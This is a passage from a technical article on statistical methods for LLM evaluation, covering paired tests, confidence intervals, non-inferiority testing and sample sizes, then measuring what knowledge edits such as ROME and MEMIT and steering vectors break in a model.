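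The exact test is conservative. In simulations of small paired evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), it gave false positives 1.0% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% for mid-p, and detected 28% of real differences, compared with 33%. Arawjo recommends mid-p. The highest false-positive rate for mid-p in any one setting was 8.7%, but this estimate is noisy because each setting had only 300 simulations. The exact test's measured rate reached 6.3%, although its true rate cannot exceed 5% by construction.

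An interval for the accuracy gain is often more informative than a p-value. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For paired right-or-wrong answers, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one break and one fix to the counts before applying the ordinary formula. In the running example, this interval runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

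### How large is the break rate?

The textbook interval for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 25 breaks among 350 previously right answers, this gives 4.4% to 9.8%. The method relies on the *central limit theorem*, which states that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. The method works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If there are no breaks, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the intervention might still break answers outside the sample.

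The *Wilson interval* avoids this by working backwards. It contains every possible true rate from which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. For an observed rate *p* among *n* answers, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The *exact interval* uses the actual probability of each count rather than a bell-curve approximation. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary.

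| Method | 25 breaks in 350 | No breaks in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 4.4% to 9.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 4.9% to 10.3% | 0% to 11.4% |
| Exact | 4.7% to 10.4% | 0% to 11.6% |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut by the statisticians Agresti and Coull for calculating the interval by hand. The evaluator adds two breaks and two unbroken answers to the counts, then uses the textbook formula. In the running example, this makes 27 breaks out of 354 and gives an interval of 4.9% to 10.4%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

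If nothing broke, an upper limit is usually all that the evaluator needs. With a true break rate of *r*, the probability of seeing no breaks among *n* answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives the highest break rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is called the *rule of three*. With no breaks in 30 answers, it gives an upper limit of 10% on the break rate, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The table gives 11.6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses the same formula to set a lower limit on how often rewording a question leaves a model's performance intact.

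### Why break-to-fix ratios are unstable

Suppose an intervention causes nine breaks and six fixes. The ratio is 1.5, which looks like clear evidence of harm. To get an interval, the evaluator first finds one for the share of discordant pairs that are breaks. The exact interval for 9 out of 15 is 32% to 84%. Dividing each limit by its complement converts it into a ratio:

0.32/0.68 ≈ 0.5 and 0.84/0.16 ≈ 5

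The data are therefore compatible with both two fixes per break and five breaks per fix. The running example has more than four times as many discordant pairs, but the interval for its ratio of breaks to fixes, 0.625, still runs from 0.36 to 1.06. With five breaks and eight fixes, the ratio would be the same but the interval would run from 0.16 to 2.2.

The method also works when the ratio is undefined. For five breaks and no fixes, the lower limits are 48% for the share of breaks and 0.92 for the ratio. Even this result doesn't quite rule out that fixes are as common as breaks, and McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion.

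### Bayesian intervals

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook method on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. They accept that the textbook method is adequate for thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse at that size, so there is no need to choose a cutoff for switching methods.

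A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test. If every rate was equally plausible (a uniform prior), then 25 breaks in 350 answers give a beta distribution for the rate, with parameters 26 and 326. Its middle 95% runs from 4.9% to 10.3%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

The Bayesian approach is more useful for complicated metrics. An evaluator can put a uniform prior on all four cells of the two-by-two table, draw thousands of tables from the posterior, and calculate any metric from each one. The middle 95% of the results is the interval, which is 0.38 to 1.03 for the running example's break-to-fix ratio.

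A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that fixes really do outnumber breaks. This is 96.8% if every share of breaks among the discordant pairs was equally plausible beforehand. That sounds more convincing than a p-value of 0.08, but both figures come from the same 65 flips. They differ mainly because the p-value includes results at least as extreme in either direction.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that, among the methods they tried for paired comparisons of two models, only the Bayesian ones had the right coverage in small samples. But in these simulations they drew the true accuracies from the same prior that their paired method assumes. This gave the method an advantage, because a Bayesian interval has correct average coverage under its own prior by construction. They tested other priors separately and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook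 ones.

Arawjo tested the paired Bayesian method on a wider range of cases, some deliberately extreme, and favours the Bonett–Price interval. In the worst setting, the Bayesian interval contained the true difference 89% of the time and the Bonett–Price interval 91.7%. Their false-positive rates were 2.3% and 1.2% respectively, both below 5%. The Bayesian method detected slightly more real differences (24% against 20%), so the results show a trade-off between power and caution more than they refute the method. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because it draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer guesses fit as the data grows.

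Both studies reject the *bootstrap* for small samples. This method recalculates a result on many random resamples of the same questions. In Arawjo's paired simulations, the basic version's intervals contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 questions and 89% with 100. Kotawala found a paired bootstrap accurate at 500 questions, so it may be adequate for the running example.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also recommends Bayesian intervals, but it treats two models as different only if their intervals don't overlap. That rule is too strict for paired data. At 70% and 73% accuracy on 500 questions, the Wilson intervals are 65.8–73.9% and 68.9–76.7%. These would overlap even if the intervention had fixed 15 answers and broken none, a result with a p-value of 0.00006.

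### Is the break rate below the tolerance?

A non-significant result does not show that nothing broke. Suppose a model got 15 of 20 questions right, and an intervention then caused three breaks and three fixes. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, but three of the 15 correct answers broke, a rate of 20% with a Wilson interval of 7% to 45%. Sayyad and colleagues found no significant difference in 41 of their 48 comparisons. They attribute this to too few recordings and don't claim that the AI judge matched the humans.

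To show that damage is small, an evaluator needs a *non-inferiority test*, which reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the break rate is at or above the tolerance unless there is enough evidence to reject that. This is equivalent to checking that the upper confidence limit is below the tolerance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this tolerance, or margin, as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and fixes it before seeing the data, as regulators require in drug trials. Otherwise, an evaluator could always choose a tolerance that the model had already met.

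For a tolerance of 5%, the evaluator needs 59 previously right answers with no breaks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one answer breaks, the evaluator needs 93. The table also shows how often an intervention with a true break rate of 1% would pass.

| Breaks allowed | Previously right answers needed | Chance of passing if the true break rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
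| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

A 59-question test would thus reject nearly half of the interventions with a true break rate of 1%. Showing that a break rate is below the 5% tolerance takes far more data when the true rate is closer to 5%. If the true rate is 3%, the evaluator needs about 630 previously correct answers for an 80% chance of showing this.

In the running example, the intervention broke 25 of the 350 previously right answers. To pass a 5% tolerance, it could have broken at most ten. It passes a 10% tolerance under the one-sided upper limit, which is 9.8%, but not under the two-sided interval, whose upper end is slightly above 10%. The evaluator therefore also has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided limit in advance.

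The result also depends on what the tolerance applies to. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out non-inferiority for a model's overall performance, where fixes can offset breaks. With a margin of two percentage points of accuracy, the running example passes easily, since its interval rules out a loss of more than 0.2 points. An evaluator who reported this as evidence that the intervention did little damage would overlook a 7.1% break rate.

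The sample size must also be fixed in advance. Suppose a team plans to test 59 answers, but extends the test to 93 if one breaks and to 124 if a second does. Each stage looks like a valid 95% test, but together they would pass an intervention with a true break rate of 5% about 9% of the time. *Sequential tests* allow evaluators to check the results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies one to 70 pairs of small language models before and after fine-tuning, with confidence limits that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. The limits failed less often than their stated error rate, usually by a factor of ten or more, so they were probably wider than necessary.

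*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) adapts the idea to updates that should change some answers. A limit on all changes would reject every such update, so the developer declares in advance which inputs the update is meant to affect, and the test applies the tolerance only to changes on other inputs. The test compares the two models' decisions with each other, so it needs no answer key.

### How many questions are enough?

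Kotawala's formula for the number of questions starts by scoring each one as +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 otherwise. The average score is the accuracy gain. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. A result is significant if the gain is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of repeated tests, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *N*, with breaks and fixes as shares of all questions, gives:

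*N* = 2.80² × (breaks + fixes − gain²) / gain²

For the running example, this is 7.85 × (0.05 + 0.08 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,130 questions. With 500 questions, a real three-point gain would be significant slightly less than half the time, and the test could reliably detect only gains of about 4.5 points or more.

The number of questions needed depends as much on the total number of flips as on the gain. If the same three-point gain came from 75 breaks and 90 fixes per 500 questions, the evaluator would need about 2,870 questions to detect it. Without pairing, each model would need its own set of about 3,550 questions. Across 40 real comparisons, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

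Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with common statistical software. Several calculators give a sample size for unpaired comparisons, which a user may try to adapt for paired ones by multiplying by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number, or 563 in the running example.

Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this estimate to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

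Kotawala applied the formula to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. A comparison is "resolved" if the benchmark has at least as many questions as the formula requires for the observed gap. Of 40 comparisons among five models on four tests, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved.

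A gap between two models can be significant by the usual standard and still count as "unresolved", because the threshold of 2.80 standard errors corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. For example, the gap between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro is unresolved, with a p-value of 0.008. Kotawala treats the measure as a check on the size of a benchmark, not as evidence that two models are equal.

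### Questions that share a source

All these calculations assume the questions are independent. If five questions concern the same passage and an intervention makes the model misread it, all five answers may break together and provide little more evidence than one broken answer would.

Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if questions from the same source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* questions per source, the variance grows by the *design effect*:

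design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation

Suppose the 350 previously right answers came from 70 passages with five questions each, and the correlation between breaks within a passage was 0.2. The design effect would be 1.8, so the 350 answers would be worth about 194 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the break rate would widen from 4.9–10.3% to 4.3–11.7%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing several problems from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, which creates versions of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider in the second case, and contained the true score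 only 51% of the time.

With so few sources, the test set itself gives a poor estimate of the correlation. Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other questions and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the concentrated test sets to between 93% and 98%. A team can often estimate the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark.

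Repeated answers to one prompt are also a cluster. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) ran a single scenario 30 times per condition. When a behaviour never appeared, the Wilson interval for its rate is 0% to 11.4%, but this describes only the model's behaviour in that scenario, as the paper acknowledges. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) resampled whole groups of trials that shared a prompt and got intervals typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

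Clustering affects paired comparisons less, because it matters only if the *differences* between the models cluster. Kotawala calculated how strongly these differences correlate within the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. The median correlation was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of nearly 2. The correlation was 0.036 for the fourth and fifth models, which are 6.6 points apart. Accounting for clustering raised the number of questions needed to resolve that gap from 433 to 13,621, and the number of unresolved gaps from four to six out of nine.

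This correction treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of all possible subjects, so it suits the claim that one model would also be better in other fields. It is too severe for a claim about MMLU-Pro's particular mix of subjects, which is the same in every run. Qiu demonstrates the difference with 500 mathematics problems grouped by topic and difficulty. Ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when the mix of groups varied from sample to sample, and 99% when Qiu held the mix fixed.

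### Many comparisons at once

An evaluator who tests 20 subjects separately at the 0.05 level has up to a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the intervention has no net effect on any of them. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 for 20 tests. A subject then needs at least ten discordant pairs, all in the same direction, for its result to be significant. If the running example's 65 flips were spread evenly over 20 subjects, each would have about three, so none could reach significance.

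The *Holm correction* is less strict and gives the same protection. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used it on 20 attempts to make AI judges agree more closely with human ones. Five had p-values below 0.05 before the correction. The paper reports in one place that three remained significant afterward, and in another that two did. The published p-values support three, since the third smallest, 0.0009, is below 0.05/18 and the fourth, 0.004, is above 0.05/17.

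Corrections also increase the number of questions needed. For the 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala calculates that the Bonferroni correction multiplies this number by 2.11, which raises the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14. If the aim is only to find subjects worth a closer look, the *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is more suitable. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which allows a few false alarms but finds more real changes.

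Non-inferiority tests need no correction if the evaluator will release a model only when every subject passes, because a subject with too many breaks still has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. However, a good model can easily fail at least one test. With 59 previously right answers in each of 20 subjects and no breaks allowed, a model with a true break rate of 1% in every subject would pass all 20 tests about once in 140,000 attempts. With 181 answers per subject and four breaks allowed in each, it would pass about 48% of the time, but the evaluator would need 3,620 previously right answers in total.

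*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes a release rule of this kind, which keeps the old model whenever the evidence is inadequate. In its small tests on images of handwritten digits, no new model passed. The paper states that it has not shown that language-model upgrades could pass with a realistic budget.

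## Measuring what a model edit breaks

Because a model edit targets a single fact, an evaluator can list in advance which answers should change and which should stay the same. Researchers usually report three scores. *Edit success* measures whether the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. *Generalization* measures whether it also does so when that question is reworded. *Locality* measures how well the edit preserves unrelated answers. Breakage shows up in the locality score, which depends heavily on the evaluator's choice of unrelated questions and method of marking the answers.

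### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues tested edits to 1,683 facts, one at a time, in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In their example, the edit is meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in New York instead of Paris. ROME, one of the editing methods they used, changes a single weight matrix so that the model's internal representation of "Eiffel Tower" leads to "New York".

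They scored each answer by comparing two probabilities. An edit succeeded if the model gave "New York" a higher probability than "Paris". The model passed a locality question if it gave the true answer a higher probability than "New York".

| Test | Example prompt | Passed before edit | Passed after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The Eiffel Tower is located in | 20.9% | 99.9% |
| Generalization | The Eiffel Tower stands in | 17.7% | 99.6% |
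| Locality, another subject | The Louvre Museum is located in | 82.4% | 79.5% |
| Locality, same subject | The colour of the Eiffel Tower is | 79.7% | 11.9% |
| Locality, with the edit in the prompt | The Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | 62.0% | 30.4% |

ROME lowered the pass rate on other questions about the same subject by 68 points, so the break rate was at least 85%. A report that gave only the first three rows would miss this, because those rows show very little damage. On the same-subject questions, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48% and the right answer 3%. It tends to answer "New York" even when the question is about the tower's colour. MEMIT, a related method that spreads the change over several layers, did no measurable harm to answers about other subjects, but its same-subject pass rate was only 17.4%.

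Wang and colleagues traced much of this leak to the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. After the edit, some heads give too much weight to the tower's name, and the model answers "New York" whatever the question was. When they restored the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the edited object fell by 54% on one of the two tests that mention the edited subject and by 90% on the other.

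### Which facts to test

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, sort locality questions by what they share with the edit. For the Eiffel Tower, the main types would look like this:

| What the question shares with the edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Who wrote *Hamlet*? |
| The subject | What colour is the Eiffel Tower? |
| The relation | Where is the Louvre? |
| The new object | Which river flows past New York? |

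They add a type of locality question for relations with several right answers. In one example, the edit concerns David Allman's discovery of a kind of immune cell, and the locality question checks whether the model still connects the cell with Michael Cancro, its other discoverer.

Whether an editing method looks safe can depend on the benchmark. In CounterFact, a widely used set of false facts for testing edits, the locality questions are about subjects other than the edited one. By contrast, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Precise Localization of Memories* that at most 0.9% of the locality questions in the three datasets they used from KnowEdit, another benchmark, are about a different subject. On one of these datasets, ROME left only 37.4% of GPT-J's answers about other attributes of the edited subject unchanged.

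An average over several types of question can also hide the problem. On UniEdit, ROME scores 96.4% for locality with the same GPT-J model. Chen and colleagues pick the starting point of each locality question at random from four options: the edit's subject, its relation, its object and an unrelated entity. Only about a quarter of the questions therefore start from the subject. Even if all the changed answers were in that quarter, about 86% of the answers to those questions would have stayed the same. Averaging therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the rest must come from differences in the facts and the scoring.

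### How to mark the answers

Evaluators commonly mark a locality question in one of three ways, each of which misses something.

| Method | The answer passes if | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the truth | It matches the answer key | Right answers in different words, and changes to answers that were already wrong |
| Old against new | The true answer is more probable than the edit's new answer | A switch to some other wrong answer |
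| Match to the unedited model | It is the same as before the edit | Whether a change did any harm |

Comparing only the probabilities of the old and new answers can miss errors that an edit introduces. Pan and colleagues used ROME to change the actress Jean Smart's occupation in Llama 2 from voice actor to cello teacher. The edited model then gave her birthplace as Hradec Králové in the Czech Republic instead of Seattle. A test that checked only whether "Seattle" was a more probable birthplace than "cello teacher" would almost certainly have missed this error.

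Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined these scores before making any edit in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They gave Llama 3 8B a set of 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. An AI judge found that the model's answer agreed with the answer key on only 33% of them. Only 0.5% of those answers matched the key exactly, so an exact-match score had almost no right answers that an edit could break.

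A more lenient score is the percentage of the correct answer's tokens that the model predicts under teacher forcing. It was 40.6% on the questions the model knew and 37.6% on those it didn't. The scores are so close because teacher forcing gives the model the earlier tokens of the answer, and much of an answer is predictable from its beginning. After "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is a good guess whatever the question was. A test that compares two answers has a similar problem. On CounterFact, the unedited model passed it on 81.2% of the questions it had answered wrongly.

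Liu and colleagues then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once. One setting in MEMIT controls how strongly it protects other knowledge, and they varied that setting by a factor of 10,000. The last score in each half of the table is the share of questions where the model's most probable first token stayed the same.

| Protection | CounterFact: exact match | Old against new | Same first token | ZsRE: exact match | Token match | Same first token |
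|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 0.2% | 38.5% | 100% |
| Strongest | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| Usual | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 5.2% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| Weakest | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 4.8% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

At the usual setting, the edits changed the first token of the model's answer on more than half of the ZsRE questions, yet both scores based on the answer key went up. The edits had probably taught the model to reply with just a name, the format used in the answer key, which would raise the scores without adding any knowledge.

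Answer-key scores can make a destructive method look like the best one. Among ten editing methods tested on ZsRE, AdaEdit had the highest exact-match and token-match scores, but it kept the same first token on only 13.8% of the questions. The ten methods' rankings on these scores were also almost unrelated between the two datasets.

As a replacement, Liu and colleagues propose *top-k overlap*. The evaluator lists the *k* most probable next tokens at the end of the question, before and after the edit, and calculates:

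overlap = number of tokens on both lists / *k*

If four of the top five tokens remain in the top five after the edit, the overlap is 80%. With *k* = 1, this is the "same first token" score in the table. A larger *k* also detects changes among the lower-ranked top tokens. Computing the score doesn't require an answer key, and, like KL divergence, it tracked the strength of MEMIT's protection perfectly.

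That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because MEMIT's protection works by penalising changes to the model's internal outputs. A score that measures change should therefore follow the strength of the protection more closely than one that measures correctness. The older scores are sometimes sensitive too. On CounterFact with Qwen 2.5 7B, the old-against-new score fell from 85.8% to 68.5% as protection weakened, and it ranked the settings perfectly.

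Top-k overlap also covers only the first token of the answer, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The score can fall when a model that used to answer "The Louvre is in Paris" now answers just "Paris", even though it has kept the fact. It can also stay high when the new answer is "The Louvre is in New York", because the first token hasn't changed. The score is useful for measuring how much an edit disturbed the model, but it can't replace a break rate.

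### Why a general benchmark is not enough

Some studies check for damage by running a general exam such as MMLU before and after an edit. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) compared this method with targeted questions, using edits that teach a model a passage of text. For each edit, they collected a related Wikipedia passage, a random one and an unrelated short fact, then measured how close in meaning the edited model's answers were to the original model's.

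With Llama 3 8B and edits from the AKEW dataset, the seven methods lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.08 to 1.17 points. On the targeted questions, similarity fell by 16.6 to 22.8 points from a starting value of 100. The paper's text names ROME as the worst method on MMLU, but its table shows that AnyEdit was.

The original model scores 100 because its own answers are the reference. Even a harmless change of wording lowers similarity, so the larger drops don't mean that the model lost a fifth of its knowledge. A frozen control would show how much of the drop is ordinary variation.

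MMLU and the targeted questions rank the seven methods in a similar order on the AKEW edits, with a rank correlation of 0.82. On a second set of edits, from UnKEBench, the published figures give a correlation of −0.61. AnyEdit lost the most MMLU accuracy there but kept the model's other answers closest to the original. The methods' MMLU scores differ by around a point, so the MMLU ranking could easily be noise. But the two tests may also detect different kinds of damage, so a developer would be wise to run both.

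### A failed edit can have perfect locality

An edit that has no effect leaves every answer the same, so its locality is 100%. Pan and colleagues therefore treat locality as invalid when edit success is low. Results from UniEdit on Llama 3.1 8B show that generalization matters too.

| | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100% | 65.2% |
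| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% | 99.97% | 83.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| SERAC | 99.0% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 89.0% |

GRACE stores edits in a lookup table and applies one only when a prompt's internal representation is close enough to a stored entry. It nearly always succeeds on the original wording and almost never disturbs other answers, but it does no better than the unedited model on questions that use the new fact in another way. SERAC sends any question that seems related to an edit to a second model, so it generalizes much better than GRACE but disturbs more unrelated answers. Averaging the scores hides this trade-off, and even an unedited model averages 65.2%.

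An edit that fails to produce the intended answer can still damage other answers. Pan and colleagues tested an editing method called Knowledge Neurons on Llama 3. The edited model gave the intended answer 17.1% of the time, down from 23.1% before editing, yet the edits changed about one in six answers to other questions about the same subject.

### "Specificity" has several meanings

Wang et al. and Liu et al. use "specificity" to mean locality. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) lists specificity, generalization and locality as three separate scores, so its "specificity" appears to mean edit success. A high specificity score could therefore mean that an edit left other facts alone or that it changed its target, depending on the paper.

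"Relation specificity" is just as confusing. Chen and colleagues use it for questions with the same relation and a different subject, such as where the Louvre is, while Pan and colleagues use it for questions with the same subject and a different relation, such as what colour the Eiffel Tower is. ROME does well on the Louvre question and badly on the colour question, so readers need to check the example questions before comparing scores.

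### Ripple effects that should happen

An edit should also change the answers that follow from it. If a model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, it should also say that the tower is in the United States and in a different time zone. Using "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" as a locality question would penalise the model for being consistent. These consequences are called *ripple effects*, and testing them requires the model to make inferences that reworded questions don't require. In one UniEdit example, the edit states that a meteorite was found in Nevada, and the test asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where it was found.

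UniEdit sorts its questions by whether the chain of facts behind each one includes the edited fact. If it does, the answer should reflect the edit, and otherwise the answer should stay the same. This rule works because UniEdit's edits are true facts from Wikidata, a public database, so they should agree with the other facts there. The rule would fail for a false edit like the one about the Eiffel Tower. If Wikidata listed the tower's country as a separate fact, the rule would require the model to keep answering "France".

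*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures intended and unintended changes separately. If an athlete changes teams, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. The paper's *positive ripple rate* is the share of dependent facts that the edited model updates correctly. Its *negative ripple rate* is the number of breaks divided by the number of all facts meant to stay the same, so it is never higher than the break rate.

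They tested five methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits, a benchmark built for this purpose.

| | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | AlphaEdit | GLAME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ripple rate | 60.5% | 58.2% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 62.5% |
| Negative ripple rate | 65.9% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 71.2% | 54.5% | 64.7% |

On average, the methods broke nearly two thirds of the facts that should have stayed the same and failed to update more than a third of those that should have changed. GLAME updated more of the dependent facts than any other method and broke the fewest other facts, so a method can propagate edits better without breaking more.

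Huang and colleagues found more breaks where the facts to be kept had similar internal representations, though this is only a correlation. Their method plans the related changes together and rejects an edit if the plan looks too risky. An evaluator should count rejected edits as unsuccessful, because otherwise a method could improve its locality score by rejecting the hard ones.

### Damage from many edits

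Many locality tests restore the original model after each edit, but a developer who keeps a model up to date would leave the edits in place. Damage too small to detect after one edit could then add up. Suppose each edit breaks 0.1% of the remaining right answers. A test with 350 right answers would show no breaks after most single edits, but after 1,000 edits only about 37% of those answers would still be right.

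Real damage need not build up so evenly, and there is little evidence on how it accumulates. Pan and colleagues made between 100 and 800 edits to GPT-J. ROME already performed poorly at 100, and with more edits all its scores approached zero, including edit success. Xiong and colleagues also report lower overall scores as the number of simultaneous edits rises from 1 to 100, but that score averages success, generalization and locality, so part of the decline comes from edits that didn't work.

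Liang and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B in five areas in turn, including general facts, safety and sentiment classification, with 500 edits in each. They tested general ability by having the model summarise conversations and answer open questions. After two areas, or 1,000 edits, the model edited with MEMIT scored close to zero on these tests. The models edited with AlphaEdit and AnyEdit also got much worse as the edits accumulated.

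AlphaEdit is supposed to prevent this by allowing only weight changes that leave its stored examples of existing knowledge unaffected. Liang and colleagues argue that each new area adds more knowledge to protect, so fewer weight changes satisfy every restriction. The order of the areas also mattered. For AlphaEdit, a better order raised the final success rate on general facts from 30% to 55%, and locality from 36% to 45%.

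These results show that repeated editing can ruin a model, but not how many edits are safe. Liang and colleagues changed the subject area along with the number of edits, so either could explain the decline. Their main results also list identical scores for MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning in seven of nine columns, which looks like a copying error. Both studies introduced a new method and used the older ones as competitors.

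An evaluator could measure accumulation directly by asking the same locality questions after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits and comparing each set of answers with the original model's. The evaluator also needs to retest the earlier edits. If one edit makes the model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, and 500 edits later it answers "Paris" again, a comparison with the original model alone would show no change.

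## Measuring what steering breaks

A model edit is either in place or not, but anyone who uses a steering vector also has to choose its strength. The formula for the steered activations is:

new activations = old activations + strength × scale × direction

The direction is the steering vector rescaled to length one. The scale is based on the typical size of activations at that layer, so a given strength pushes activations by a comparable amount in different layers. At a strength of zero nothing changes, and at a high enough strength the model writes gibberish.

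Each steering strength has its own table of fixes and breaks, so the damage is a curve across strengths. Suppose the running example came from steering at medium strength. The rows for the other two strengths are invented.

| Strength | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18 | 4 | 14 | 1.1% |
| Medium (running example) | 40 | 25 | 15 | 7.1% |
| Strong | 55 | 90 | −35 | 25.7% |

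An evaluator who picked the steering strength with the highest accuracy would choose medium. Medium steering gets one more answer right overall than weak steering, but it breaks six times as many correct answers.

Comparing two steering methods at one strength each has a similar problem, because the method with fewer breaks may have had the weaker setting. It is fairer to test each method at several strengths, plot the benefit against the damage, and compare the methods where their benefits are equal. The evaluator should also choose the final strength on one set of questions and report the result on another, because otherwise the best of a dozen strengths will look good partly by luck.

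### Does steering beat prompting?

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the largest set of such curves in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They tested 23 methods (19 kinds of activation steering, two of prompting and two of fine-tuning) on two sizes of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests, and most methods were tested on 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

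Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One is this grade for the concept, and eleven measure side effects:

- the relevance and fluency of the answers
- scores on tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

The other three metrics cover how well the steering works in other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

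Benefit and damage generally rose together as the strength increased. The better prompting method has another language model write an instruction for each concept and puts it in front of the user's request. No activation steering method expressed the concept more clearly than this method without also causing more damage overall.

The table shows part of the trade-off for four methods on the larger Gemma model, using 50 of the concepts and English requests. All three grades are out of 2.

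| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Same prompt template for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

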